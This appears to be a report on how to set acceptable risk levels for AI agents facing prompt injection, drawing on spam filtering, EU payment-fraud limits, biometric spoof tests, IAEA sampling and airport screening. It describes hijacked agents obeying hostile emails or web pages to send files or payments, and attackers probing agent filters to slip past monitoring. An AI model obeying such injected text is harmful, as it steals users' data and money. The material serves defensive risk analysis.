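A large email provider checks both who sent a message and what it contains. Authentication tests whether the message comes from the domain it claims, such as a bank's. Under the SPF standard, the domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send its mail. A second standard, DKIM, adds a cryptographic signature to each message. A third, DMARC, compares the domain in the visible "From" line with the ones that passed SPF or DKIM, and lets the owner say what should happen to messages that fail.

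Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* requires SPF, DKIM and DMARC from bulk senders, meaning anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Gmail may delay messages without SPF and DKIM, reject them, or put them in the spam folder.

Authentication can't show that a sender is honest, because a scammer can register a new domain and set up authentication correctly. Providers therefore also track how each domain and IP address has behaved. Google's *Email sender guidelines* warn that when several senders share an IP address, any one sender's activity affects the reputation of all of them. Content filters then check for suspicious wording, links and attachments.

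Reputation could protect agents too. The injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in the web archive were on only 285 hosts, so a browser agent with a good blocklist could avoid most of them. A blocklist would help much less against hostile text that a stranger posts on a reputable site. Sender checks have a similar gap, since a hostile email from a supplier's hijacked account would pass all of them.

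### Why providers let some spam through

A job offer lost in the spam folder usually does more harm than an unwanted advert in the inbox. Providers therefore set their cut-off to protect wanted mail and accept that some spam will get through.

The cost rule for filters sets that cut-off. By Kaspersky's count, about 45% of email is spam. Suppose that hiding a wanted message is 100 times as bad as delivering a spam message. The filter should then flag a message only if its evidence ratio is above (55/45) × 100, or about 122. With the same 100-to-1 weighting but only 8 hostile items per million, the ratio would have to be above about 12.5 million. A missed injection can do far more harm than a missed advert, which would lower that number, but spam filters still have a much easier job because spam is so common.

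Google has advertised for years that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Such a figure is hard to check, because a provider knows only about messages its filter caught or someone reported. If a filter catches 999,000 bad messages and users report another 1,000, the measured catch rate is 99.9%. But if users report only one in ten of the bad messages they receive, 10,000 got through and the true rate is about 99.0%.

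The error would probably be larger for prompt injections, because someone who can't see an injection written in white text on a white background has no reason to report the message.

### Five complaints in 5,000 messages

Marking a message as spam affects how Gmail treats the sender's later mail. Google calculates each sender's complaint rate daily. It tells bulk senders to keep the rate below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. For a company that sends 5,000 messages a day, those limits are about 5 and 15 complaints.

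Gmail's penalties increase with the sender's spam rate. A rate above 0.1% hurts delivery, and Google's *Top 10 Gmail sender issues* warns that a persistently high rate can lead Gmail to classify more of the sender's messages as spam. Above 0.3%, the sender also loses access to mitigation, Google's term for help with delivery problems, until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven consecutive days. Google tightened enforcement of its sender requirements in November 2025 and now temporarily or permanently rejects some mail that doesn't comply.

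Senders can follow their own complaint rate on Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*, which gives an honest company time to fix a problem before it becomes serious. The company can remove people who no longer want its mail from its list, or make it easier to unsubscribe. The limit works on companies that need to keep reaching Gmail users, but a criminal can abandon a domain with a bad record and register another.

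These limits apply to senders, and every complaint counts equally toward them, whether the message was a newsletter or an attempt to steal a password. Google sets no comparable public limit on how much abuse Gmail itself may let through.

An attacker who emails 20 company assistants would escape the complaint limits. Twenty messages are far below the bulk threshold, and Google's sender requirements don't cover mail to Workspace accounts, the kind that businesses use. If the instructions are invisible, recipients may not complain anyway. Complaint limits help against attacks that depend on volume, but an attack on an agent may need only one message.

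### When a bank may skip the second check

European law normally requires strong customer authentication for electronic payments. The payer must prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. This stops some fraud but also makes honest customers abandon purchases.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) therefore lets a payment provider, such as a bank, skip the check for remote payments that it considers low-risk. The provider must score each payment as it happens and find no warning signs, such as unusual spending, malware or a recipient in a high-risk location. Its overall fraud rate must also be at or below a limit that tightens as the payment gets larger. The table shows these limits and the expected fraud on the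 largest payment allowed at each step:

| Largest payment | Limit for cards | Expected fraud | Limit for bank transfers | Expected fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €0.13 | 0.015% | €0.015 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €0.15 | 0.01% | €0.025 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €0.05 | 0.005% | €0.025 |

The expected fraud is the fraud-rate limit multiplied by the payment, which is a version of the expected-loss rule for agents. For cards, the tighter limit at €250 roughly makes up for the larger payment, and the limit at €500 cuts the expected fraud to a third of its level at €250. A provider with a fraud rate of 0.05% could skip authentication for card payments up to €250 but not for larger ones.

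This calculation assumes that a payment is as risky as the provider's average. The official rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type over 90 days, and it combines authenticated and unauthenticated payments. Suppose 90% of a provider's card payments by value are authenticated and have a fraud rate of 0.03%, while the other 10% are unauthenticated and have a rate of 0.3%. The overall rate is 0.057%, which meets the limit for €250, even though the unauthenticated payments have five times the permitted rate. Authorities can see this difference because the regulation lets them ask for the fraud rate under each exemption.

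Fraud counts towards the limit even if the provider gets the money back. An agent's developer would benefit from likewise counting hijacks it undid, since the next one may be harder to reverse.

A provider that exceeds a limit must tell the authorities immediately and explain how it will bring the rate down. If the rate stays above the limit for two quarters in a row, the provider must stop using the exemption for payments of that size. It can resume after one quarter within the limit, once it has given the authorities evidence. Auditors check the method and the reported rates every year, and at least every three years the auditor must come from outside the company.

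The EU is replacing its payments law, but these limits still apply. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, leaving a second reading in the European Parliament. The steps after that include 21 months for member states to adopt the directive accompanying the new regulation, according to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Providers will have to share fraud information, check that a recipient's name matches the account, and offer spending limits, according to A&O Shearman's *European Council and Parliament reach provisional agreement on EU payments package*.

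### Nine cents in every €100

The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) collect fraud figures from payment providers. The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) gives these rates for 2024, as a share of the value of payments:

| Type of payment | Fraud rate |
|---|---|
| All payments | 0.002% |
| Bank transfers | 0.001% |
| All card payments | 0.033% |
| Card payments in person | 0.007% |
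| Remote card payments | 0.091% |
| Remote card payments under the risk-analysis exemption | 0.08% to 0.09% |

A provider whose fraud rate equaled the 0.091% average for remote card payments could skip authentication only for payments up to €100, because that rate is above the limit for €250. The comparison is rough because the official calculation leaves out some payments, such as those a merchant initiates under an earlier agreement.

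Providers used the exemption for payments that looked safe. These payments had about the same fraud rate as remote card payments in general, even though the payer never completed the second check. The check still seems to matter, since card payments within the European Economic Area were about twice as likely to be fraudulent without it.

Criminals have adapted to these rules. The EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters may be targeting payments that fall under common exemptions. The average fraudulent card payment was €76, more than the €36 average for all card payments but still below the first step of €100. Fraudsters also increasingly persuade people to make bank transfers themselves, which gets around authentication because the real customer completes it. This accounted for 74% of transfer fraud by value in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier.

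The card fraud rate nevertheless stayed between 0.026% and 0.034% in every half-year from 2022 to 2024. That stability is part of what makes a limit based on past fraud useful. But total payment fraud rose 17% in 2024 to €4.2 billion, and in Ireland it rose by more than a quarter in 2025, to €180 million, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026).

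### Who ends up paying?

A provider that uses an exemption to skip authentication takes on liability for unauthorised payments. It therefore has good reason to use the exemption carefully, because it gains from easier payments but also pays for the resulting fraud.

In practice, customers bore 38% of the losses from card fraud and about 85% of those from fraudulent transfers in 2024. The EBA and ECB suspect that some countries interpret "authorised" too broadly. If a customer completes authentication during a scam, the bank may treat the payment as authorised and refuse a refund.

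A payment made by a hijacked agent may look to the bank more like one from a customer who fell for a scam than one from a stolen card. The user has given the agent permission to pay, and the payment may come from the usual device and account. Unless the developer, the bank and the user have agreed in advance who covers the loss, a low fraud rate does little to help a user who loses money.

A refund often moves the loss from the customer to a bank or a shop, while the thief keeps the money. Payment providers reported that they, their customers and others lost about €3.8 billion to fraud in 2024. That is around 90% of the value of that year's fraud, although some of the losses may come from frauds in other years. Losses grew faster than fraud did, which the EBA and ECB read as a sign that providers had become worse at recovering stolen funds.

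### Could an agent qualify?

A measured loss rate can set a sensible threshold when each loss has a cap, someone counts the losses reliably, and a known party can undo them or pay for them. There must also be enough losses to measure. Remote card payments meet these conditions fairly well, but agents meet them unevenly:

| Condition | Agent that makes payments | Agent that reads and sends mail |
|---|---|---|
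| Cap on losses | Yes, if ordinary software limits the total | Hard to set for confidential data |
| Reliable count | Mostly, because payments leave a record | Only for hijacks that someone notices |
| Way to undo the loss | Often, for small card payments | No, once a stranger has the data |
| Known party that pays | Only if a contract or law settles it | Unclear, and third parties may suffer |
| Enough losses to measure | Possibly, for frequent small payments | Unlikely |

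Among AI agents, one that makes small card payments is the closest comparison. Suppose an agent service makes 1 million payments of €50 in a quarter, worth €50 million in total. A fraud limit of 0.13% would allow €65,000 of losses, or 130 hijacks of €500 each. That could be acceptable if the developer refunds every victim. This target is much looser than the one hijack a year in the earlier example, where each hijack cost $10,000.

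The cap has to cover repeated payments as well as single ones, because an agent that can pay €500 without approval could do so 20 times. European rules for very small remote payments allow at most €30 at a time and require authentication again once the total passes €100 or after five payments in a row. A developer could set a similar running limit for each user.

When the European rules require strong authentication, as they can for larger payments, the provider must show the payer the amount and the recipient, and the resulting code works only for that combination. If hostile text later makes the agent change the recipient, the code becomes invalid. This protects the user only if they read the details before approving, and people who approve requests all day often don't read them.

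Quarterly measurement is too slow for an attack that spreads across many agents at once. Suppose one hostile page causes 10,000 agents to pay €500 each in an afternoon, or €5 million in total. If the payments all go through a provider that handles €10 billion of remote card payments a quarter, they add only 0.05 percentage points to its fraud rate. A provider that started at 0.06% would still be below the €100 limit of 0.13%. The developer therefore needs an alarm that reacts within minutes and a limit on how much all its agents together can pay to a new recipient.

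It also has to find out why a bad payment happened. The agent may have obeyed hostile text, misread an invoice, or carried out a request the user later regretted. European payment providers must keep detailed, timestamped logs that let them reconstruct each transaction. An agent's log would also need to include what the agent had read before it made the payment.

### Thefts that nobody counts

Data theft meets almost none of these conditions. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner doesn't see a loss as they would on an account statement after a stolen payment. The victim may learn of the theft only months later, when someone uses the information, and may never connect it to the agent. The harm can also reach customers or colleagues whose details were in the mailbox and who never chose to use an agent.

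The measured rate of theft is only:

measured rate = true rate × share of thefts noticed

If people notice only 1 in 100 thefts, the true rate is 100 times the measured one. A limit on the measured rate would then discourage developers from looking for thefts. A developer that installed better monitoring would report more thefts and might have to restrict its agent, while a competitor that did little monitoring would appear safe.

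Rare losses would be hard to measure even if victims noticed every one. Card fraud is common enough to measure, since about 17 million card payments, or 1 in 6,500, were fraudulent in 2024. But if an email assistant averages one serious theft a year, 78% of quarters will have none. If it becomes ten times as dangerous, about 8% of quarters will still have none. A developer who waits for two bad quarters may therefore act only after several thefts.

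A developer can estimate how many thefts go unnoticed by staging some. Testers could plant instructions telling the agent to send dummy files to an address they control, then count how many of these transfers the monitoring detects. Suppose it detects 20 out of 200, or 10%, and also finds three real thefts in the same quarter. The best estimate of the number of real thefts that quarter is then 30, though so few cases would be consistent with anything from about 6 to 88.

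Even if the monitoring finds no real thefts that quarter, there could have been up to 30 by the rule of three. This estimate assumes real thefts are as easy to detect as staged ones, but thieves who practise against the same monitoring will try to make theirs harder to find.

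## How do biometrics, airports and nuclear inspectors plan for a determined adversary?

Phone makers, nuclear inspectors and airport screeners prepare for attacks they rarely or never see. They don't have good estimates of how often someone will attack, so they mostly ask how likely their defences are to stop someone who does. The answer depends on what they assume the attacker can do.

### Strangers and fakes

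A phone that unlocks with a face or fingerprint can wrongly accept a stranger who happens to have one similar to the owner's, or someone who presents a fake, such as a photo of the owner. The false acceptance rate is the share of random strangers' attempts that the phone accepts. The Android Developers Blog (2018) explains that this rate reveals little about resistance to attack, because it is based on random inputs and excludes people actively trying to get in. Google therefore added a spoof acceptance rate, the share of attempts with a fake that succeed.

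Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* requires phones in the strongest class to accept at most 1 in 50,000 attempts by strangers and at most 7% of attempts with fakes, a limit 3,500 times as high. A phone that met only the limit for strangers could still unlock for every printed photo of its owner.

The stranger rate is also much easier to measure, because testers don't have to make fakes and can compare every volunteer with every other. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2021) applies the rule of three to this rate. Under that rule, testers need 150,000 comparisons without a match to show that the rate is below 1 in 50,000. About 550 volunteers can supply that many. Because each person appears in many pairs, the comparisons provide somewhat less evidence than 150,000 independent ones would.

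To measure the spoof rate, Android's testers first search for the phone's weakest point. For a face, they cut a photo along its outline, bend it at the cheeks to imitate depth, and cut holes for the eyes so that a phone that checks for blinks detects the tester's own. They then move the photo around the phone in steps of 10 degrees until they find the position that unlocks it most reliably. They measure the rate only after this search, with at least 10 people's faces and at least 10 attempts on each.

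Agent tests often count the attempts made while searching for an attack that works, as in the 0.5% attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan competition. Under Android's method, testers would search freely, pick the best text for each scenario, and measure the success rate by replaying only that text. That rate would be much higher, and closer to what a well-prepared attacker could achieve.

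Android also counts a fake only if it would unlock the phone with spoof detection switched off. A similar rule for agents would count an attack only if it works on the same agent without its defences. Otherwise, testers could make any filter look good by filling the test with attacks the model would have ignored anyway.

The minimum test is small, so if 7 of 100 attempts with fakes succeed, the true rate could be from about 3% to 14%, even if the attempts are independent. Android recommends larger tests with a margin of error of 5 percentage points, and notes that this would put the true rate between 2% and 12%. A phone that barely passes might therefore open on more than 1 in 10 attempts with fakes.

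### The fake that works best

The international standard for testing whether biometric systems detect fakes is ISO/IEC 30107-3 (*Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3*, 2023). It recommends repeated rounds of testing to find effective fakes, and its main error rate covers one type of fake at a time. *ISO/IEC 30107 Series*, nivratti's guide to the standard, gives the example of a system that blocks every printed photo but misses half of the photos and videos played back on a screen. The tester has to report the two rates separately, as 0% for prints and 50% for screens.

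If testers averaged the success rates for prints and screens instead, the result would depend on how many of each they tried. With equal numbers, the average would be 25%. With 19 prints for every screen, it would be 2.5%, below Android's 7%. In either case, a thief who knew about the weakness would use a screen and succeed half the time.

Android's limits only partly follow this reasoning. The 7% applies to all fakes together and to the simpler ones, called Level A. More demanding fakes, called Level B, may succeed up to 20% of the time. A phone can belong to the strongest class even if a single type of fake succeeds 40% of the time, though Android strongly recommends keeping each type to 7%. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports criticism that even 7% is too lenient for a class described as strong and should be closer to 1%.

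An agent's developer could likewise report a separate attack success rate for each technique and each channel, and apply its threshold to the highest. Suppose a test contains 950 attacks that tell the agent to ignore its instructions and 50 that pose as a notice from the company's access control system. If none of the first group and 20 of the second succeed, the average success rate is 2%, but the threshold would apply to the 40% rate for the fake notices.

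This is harder to do for agents than for phones. Fake faces come in a few physical forms, such as prints, screens and masks, and a new form usually requires new materials or equipment, whereas a new type of prompt injection requires only a new idea. Even for phones, Android warns that its face test covers copies of the owner's face but not other tricks, such as LEDs or special patterns, which future research may show to be effective.

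### Five tries

A phone can also limit how often someone may try. FIDO's requirements allow at most five attempts. Combining that limit with Android's rates shows which attackers it stops:

| Attacker | Chance per try | Chance within five tries |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger using their own face | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Thief with an average fake | 7% | 30% |
| Thief with the most effective permitted fake | 40% | 92% |

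If each try is independent, the limit on attempts works well against strangers but poorly against a thief with a good fake. Android also limits the time between PIN, pattern or password checks. Even in the strongest biometric class, users must enter one of these at least every 72 hours. In the weaker classes, they must do so at least every 24 hours, and also after the phone has been idle for four hours or has rejected three attempts.

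A 30% chance that a fake will unlock a phone is tolerable largely because the thief first needs the phone and a good copy of the owner's face or fingerprint, and a successful attack opens only that phone. Someone who sends hostile text to agents faces no comparable obstacles.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries with nuclear programmes are not secretly diverting material to weapons. Its inspectors can't measure everything, so they plan their checks around the "significant quantity", which the agency's safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make a nuclear explosive (IAEA, 2022). For plutonium, this is 8 kg.

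The inspectors also need a target for the chance of detection. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* describes that chance as the probability of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to yield a significant quantity.

Suppose a store has N = 1,000 containers, each holding 0.8 kg of plutonium. A cheat who wants 8 kg must empty d = 10 of them and falsify the records. If inspectors open n containers at random, each emptied one has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping. The chance that all of them escape is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b, the accepted chance of missing the theft, gives:

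n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

For a 95% chance of detection, b is 5%. The tenth root of 0.05 is about 0.741, so n is 1,000 × 0.259, or about 260 containers. This is slightly more than needed, because the formula treats each emptied container's chance of being missed as independent of the others, when each one that inspectors miss makes them slightly more likely to open the rest. The exact answer is 258, and *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* shows that the IAEA's formula never overshoots by more than three items in cases relevant to the agency's work.

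The sample depends heavily on how many containers the cheat has to falsify:

| Containers falsified | Containers to check out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 950 |
| 2 | 777 |
| 10 | 259 |
| 50 | 59 |
| 100 | 30 |

A cheat could respond by taking 80 grams from each of 100 containers. Inspectors would then need to check only 30, but they would have to detect that a container was 10% short, which takes a more precise measurement than detecting that it was empty. An IAEA technical manual therefore gives separate sample-size calculations for simple pass-or-fail checks and for precise measurements.

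This calculation does not use the base rate of cheating. Inspectors need 259 containers whether one country in ten is cheating or none is. This is a big advantage when nobody knows the base rate, as with hostile content. The base rate matters again once a check raises an alarm, for the same reason that it determines a filter's precision. If almost every country is honest, most alarms will be measurement errors, so inspectors have to investigate before they accuse anyone.

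The calculation still requires judgements about how much material matters and what chance of missing it is acceptable. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group spent several years on these questions before it proposed provisional goals in 1977. The goals covered the quantity of material, the chance of detection, the chance of a false alarm and the time within which inspectors should detect a theft. The time limit exists because detecting a theft does little good after someone has used the material to build a bomb.

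### Making the attacker act ten times

A developer could use the same formula to decide how many of an agent's actions a person should review. Suppose a company's agent makes 1,000 payments a week, and a thief wants $5,000. If the agent can pay any amount, the thief needs only one bad payment, and reviewers would have to check 950 of the 1,000 for a 95% chance of catching it. If ordinary software caps each payment at $500, the thief needs ten, and reviewers need to check only 259 for the same chance of catching at least one.

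The loss also depends on when the review happens. If the reviewers check each payment as the agent makes it, about three of the thief's payments will go through on average before the review catches one, for a loss of roughly $1,400. If the company held all the week's payments until the review was complete, it would lose nothing whenever the review caught the thief, but suppliers might not want to wait.

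The method gives little protection when a single action does the damage. A thief who wants one confidential file needs the agent to send only one email, as in the first row of the table. Checking 26% of outgoing mail would stop the theft only 26% of the time, even if the reviewers recognised every bad message. The developer has to check every such action automatically or remove the agent's permission to perform it.

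### People miss what they rarely see

When nuclear inspectors plan their sampling, they assume that an inspector who opens an empty container will notice it is empty. Airport screeners often miss a weapon that is right in front of them, and they do so more often when weapons are rare.

*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, a 2005 paper by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects, similar to X-rays of bags. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. The tools were no harder to see, so the increase came from rarity alone.

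The effect gets stronger as items get rarer. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a phone game in which players search bags for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Most of the base rates for hostile content are even lower.

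Training doesn't prevent the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and American airport screeners. The paper also lists remedies that have failed, including showing people which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at yet, filming them as they searched, and making them wait before answering.

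Anyone who reviews an agent's actions by hand will probably have this problem too, on top of the habit of approving whatever the agent requests. An automated filter that judges each item separately doesn't have this problem, because its miss rate for a given attack stays the same however many harmless items it has just examined. It could develop a similar weakness if its developer retrained it on recent traffic that contained hardly any attacks.

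### Fake guns in real bags

One remedy is to show screeners threats more often. Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, in which a computer adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately displays a message that the threat was fake. The system also gives supervisors a continuous measure of each screener's performance, and screeners who fall below the standard for a month need more training.

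A study of newly trained American screeners suggests that the fakes can also improve detection. Hopkin describes it in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The screeners searched five sets of bags, and banned objects were rare in all but the fourth. They did better on that set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth, when the objects were rare again.

Becker and colleagues tested whether spreading planted targets throughout the work helps people find the real ones. They asked 102 students to find a letter T among similar shapes, with a T in 10% of the displays. In some blocks, the researchers added 50 displays that always contained a T and gave feedback after each one. The students then found more of the ordinary Ts, and their false alarms stayed rare.

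In a second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often each letter appeared among the planted targets. The more often they planted a letter, the more the students improved at finding it. If they planted only one of the two letters, the students got no better at finding the other. An eye-tracking experiment suggested that this happened because planted targets drew people's attention towards shapes that resembled them, rather than making them search more of the display.

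Other evidence is less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier version of the method, which used bursts of frequent targets, also increased false alarms. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection more than having two people read each scan.

An agent's developer could plant harmless test attacks among the items that people review. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 flagged items a week, and one is a real attack. Adding 20 test attacks a week would raise the share of attacks, real or planted, from 0.1% to about 2%. It would also give the developer about 1,000 tests a year from which to estimate how often reviewers miss an attack. The software would have to stop the agent from acting on any test attack that a reviewer approved.

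The developer would also have to keep changing the planted attacks. The result with the two letters suggests that reviewers who see only crude commands to ignore instructions would get better at spotting those, but not at spotting a false payment request in an ordinary-looking invoice. Their measured miss rate would fall while the more dangerous attacks still got through.

### Sixty-seven failures in 70 tests

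Projected images test only the person watching the X-ray screen. To test a whole checkpoint, officials send people through it with hidden weapons. ABC News obtained the results of one such exercise by the US Department of Homeland Security. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners failed 67 of 70 tests.

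In *How Not to Red Team*, Zenko quotes the department's inspector general as telling Congress that the testers had no "specialized background or training". A skilled attacker would presumably have done at least as well.

Screeners failed 67 of the 70 tests, which puts the true failure rate between about 88% and 99% if the tests were independent. That was enough to reveal a serious problem, but 70 tests could not have shown that the checkpoints were good. Even if screeners had caught all 70 testers, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 4%, by the rule of three. A developer can likewise use a small covert test of an agent to find serious problems, but not to prove that the agent is safe.

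Screeners did somewhat better in 2017, when ABC News reported a failure rate of more than half, and possibly around 80%. The inspector general's official summary (DHS OIG, 2017) gives no numbers because the results are secret, but it reports weaknesses in the screeners' performance, the equipment and the procedures, which a test of the X-ray operators alone would probably have missed.

Finding a weakness doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2019 report by the US government's audit office, criticised the TSA for not setting deadlines to deal with the vulnerabilities its own covert tests had revealed. In 2026 CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that another round of secret tests had led investigators to raise serious concerns, partly about the new policy of letting passengers keep their shoes on. Five months later, the TSA had not responded.

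Despite these failure rates, attacks on American flights have been very rare. This suggests that a lack of attacks is weak evidence that the screening works, since few people may be trying and other measures may stop those who do. Similarly, a lack of known hijackings is weak evidence that a developer's agent is secure.

### A trial run without a weapon

Airports can't search every passenger thoroughly, so they have to choose whom to search. From 1999, an American system called CAPS compared passengers with a secret profile and flagged those who seemed most suspicious. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) argued that using a profile made the system easier to beat than one that chose passengers at random.

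Passengers know when they have had an extra search, so a terrorist group can find out which of its members the system doesn't flag, without learning what the profile contains. The group sends a member on an ordinary flight with no weapon. If the system flags that person, the group sends someone else. Once a member repeatedly passes without a flag, the group gives that person a weapon.

Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that an airport can search 8% of passengers thoroughly, and that a thorough search catches 75% of armed terrorists while the basic check catches 25%. If the airport picks all 8% at random, its chance of catching a terrorist is 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92, or 29%. If it picks 6% by profile and 2% at random, a terrorist who never matches the profile can only be picked at random, so the chance falls to 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.98, or 26%. A terrorist group can look for such a member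 by sending people on trial flights and seeing who gets flagged. In the simulations, profiling did worse than random selection when the group required four trial flights without a flag, and after six the profile added nothing.

The difference of three percentage points depends on invented catch rates, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Improving the basic check had a larger effect. When Chakrabarti and Strauss raised that check's catch rate from 25% to 40%, the random system's overall catch rate rose from 29% to about 43%, because 92% of passengers got only the basic check.

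Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied that trial flights can also put attackers off. They imagined a lone terrorist who attacks only if his chance of success is at least 25%. He has a 60% chance of matching the profile. Flagged passengers get through with a weapon 15% of the time, and others 80%. Without a trial flight, his chance of success is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80%, or 41%, so he attacks. With one, he learns whether the system flags him, and gives up if it does. His overall chance of carrying out a successful attack then falls to 0.4 × 80%, or 32%.

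They also doubted that a group could always find another member the system would trust, but agreed that better basic screening for everyone might do more good than better profiling.

An agent's filter is easier to probe than CAPS. The attacker can set up a dummy account, send it harmless messages in different styles and from different addresses, and see which ones the agent reads without a warning. If a message triggers a warning, the attacker can change it instead of giving up. A developer can therefore take little reassurance from Martonosi and Barnett's objections. Their advice about basic screening does apply, because an attacker who has learned to avoid the extra checks still has to get past the checks applied to every item.

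### The square root of suspicion

Concentrating checks on the most suspicious people may not be best, even if nobody probes the system. *Strong profiling not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) models a search for one wrongdoer in a large population, where the authorities know exactly how likely each person is to be that wrongdoer. Each check selects a person at random, with probabilities the authorities choose, and the checkers don't remember whom they have already cleared.

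Let p be the probability that a given person is the wrongdoer, and q the probability that a check selects them. Reaching that person takes 1/q checks on average, so the expected number of checks needed to find the wrongdoer is the sum of p/q over everyone. If q equals p, which Press calls strong profiling, every term is 1 and the sum is the number of people. Choosing everyone with equal probability gives the same result, so strong profiling has no advantage. It wastes checks on the same suspicious but innocent people.

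Finding a wrongdoer takes the fewest checks on average when each person's chance of being selected is proportional to the square root of their probability of being the wrongdoer. According to Scientific American's *Face Value*, someone nine times as likely as average to be a terrorist should get three times as many searches. Suppose 100 people out of 1,000 are each nine times as risky as any of the others. Finding the wrongdoer takes 800 checks on average under the square-root rule, compared with 1,000 under both equal selection and strong profiling, which selects people in proportion to their risk.

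*Enhanced Security Checks at Airports* (Meng, 2012) objected that Press had solved the wrong problem for airports. Press minimised the average number of checks, which makes sense if the authorities can keep looking until they find the person. But a terrorist with a bomb has to be stopped the first time, so the aim should be to minimise the chance that the terrorist gets through a single checkpoint. The best plan is then to search the riskiest people first until time runs out.

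In Meng's example, an airport can search 220 of 880 people, some much riskier than others. The terrorist escapes 75% of the time if the airport chooses at random, about 34% under the square-root rule and 15% if it searches the 220 riskiest. The more chances the airport has to catch the same person, the closer the best plan comes to giving everyone the same chance of being searched, which also has the advantage that the airport doesn't need to know who is risky.

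For an agent, Meng's reasoning suits a single hostile email that could steal a file, and Press's suits a search for an attacker who keeps sending messages. Both assume that the risk scores are accurate and stay accurate. An attacker who can probe the filter will make the next message look low-risk, and a plan that never checks low-risk messages would then catch nothing.

A developer could therefore check everything automatically, run most of the thorough checks on the riskiest items, and run the rest on items chosen at random. Suppose the system thoroughly inspects a random 5% of the items that look safe. A single disguised email has a 95% chance of avoiding inspection, so this does little to protect the first victim. But if the attacker sends 100 such emails, there is a 99.4% chance that the system inspects at least one. If the inspection detects the attack, the developer can block the same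 text for everyone else.

### What a failed attack costs

Terrorists caught with a bomb are likely to go to prison, and a country caught diverting plutonium may face sanctions. Defences that catch even a modest share of attempts can therefore discourage people from trying. Someone caught sending a hostile email from a disposable account usually loses only the account, so they can send another 100 messages despite a 95% detection rate that might deter a government.

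Successful attacks on agents can also spread further, whereas a fake finger opens one person's phone and a smuggled weapon threatens one flight. A developer can adopt Android's method of searching for the best attack before measuring it, but would be unwise to adopt its 7% limit. If 7% of attempts succeeded against an email assistant with 100,000 users, an attacker who sent each user one message would succeed about 7,000 times.

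## What do developers and public bodies require before release?

No developer, standards body or law appears to set a maximum attack success rate for releasing an agent. Some developers publish their agents' rates, and public bodies tell organisations to reduce the risk. Agents have no counterpart to Android's 7% limit on accepting fake faces or the European fraud limits for payments. Much of the recent advice is about limiting what an agent can do after an attack succeeds.

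### Published rates are not pass marks

In June 2026 VentureBeat compared what four developers had disclosed about prompt injection and found that no two disclosures matched. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 covered tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, for known attacks on the connectors that link the model to outside services. Google said Gemini 3 was more resistant but gave no number, and the attack tests in its separate safety framework report didn't include prompt injection. Meta had no comparable card for its open-weight models, but it had tested its LlamaFirewall safeguards on AgentDojo, where they cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%.

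These documents show what the developers measured, but not that a model had to reach any particular level. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 even though it scored 0.963, down from 0.998 for an earlier model. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 even though, as its card disclosed, it did worse than Opus 4.7 in the coding test. Neither company seems to have required a new model to match the old one on these tests. Both decisions may still have been sensible, because a new model can be better in other ways and the safeguards around it can make up the difference.

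A published rate may also come from a different product than the one a customer uses. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic measured its low browser rates for Opus 4.8 on products with all the safeguards running, and that companies building their own agents on the model don't get those safeguards automatically. It advises buyers to run their own attacks and set a pass threshold, but doesn't suggest a threshold.

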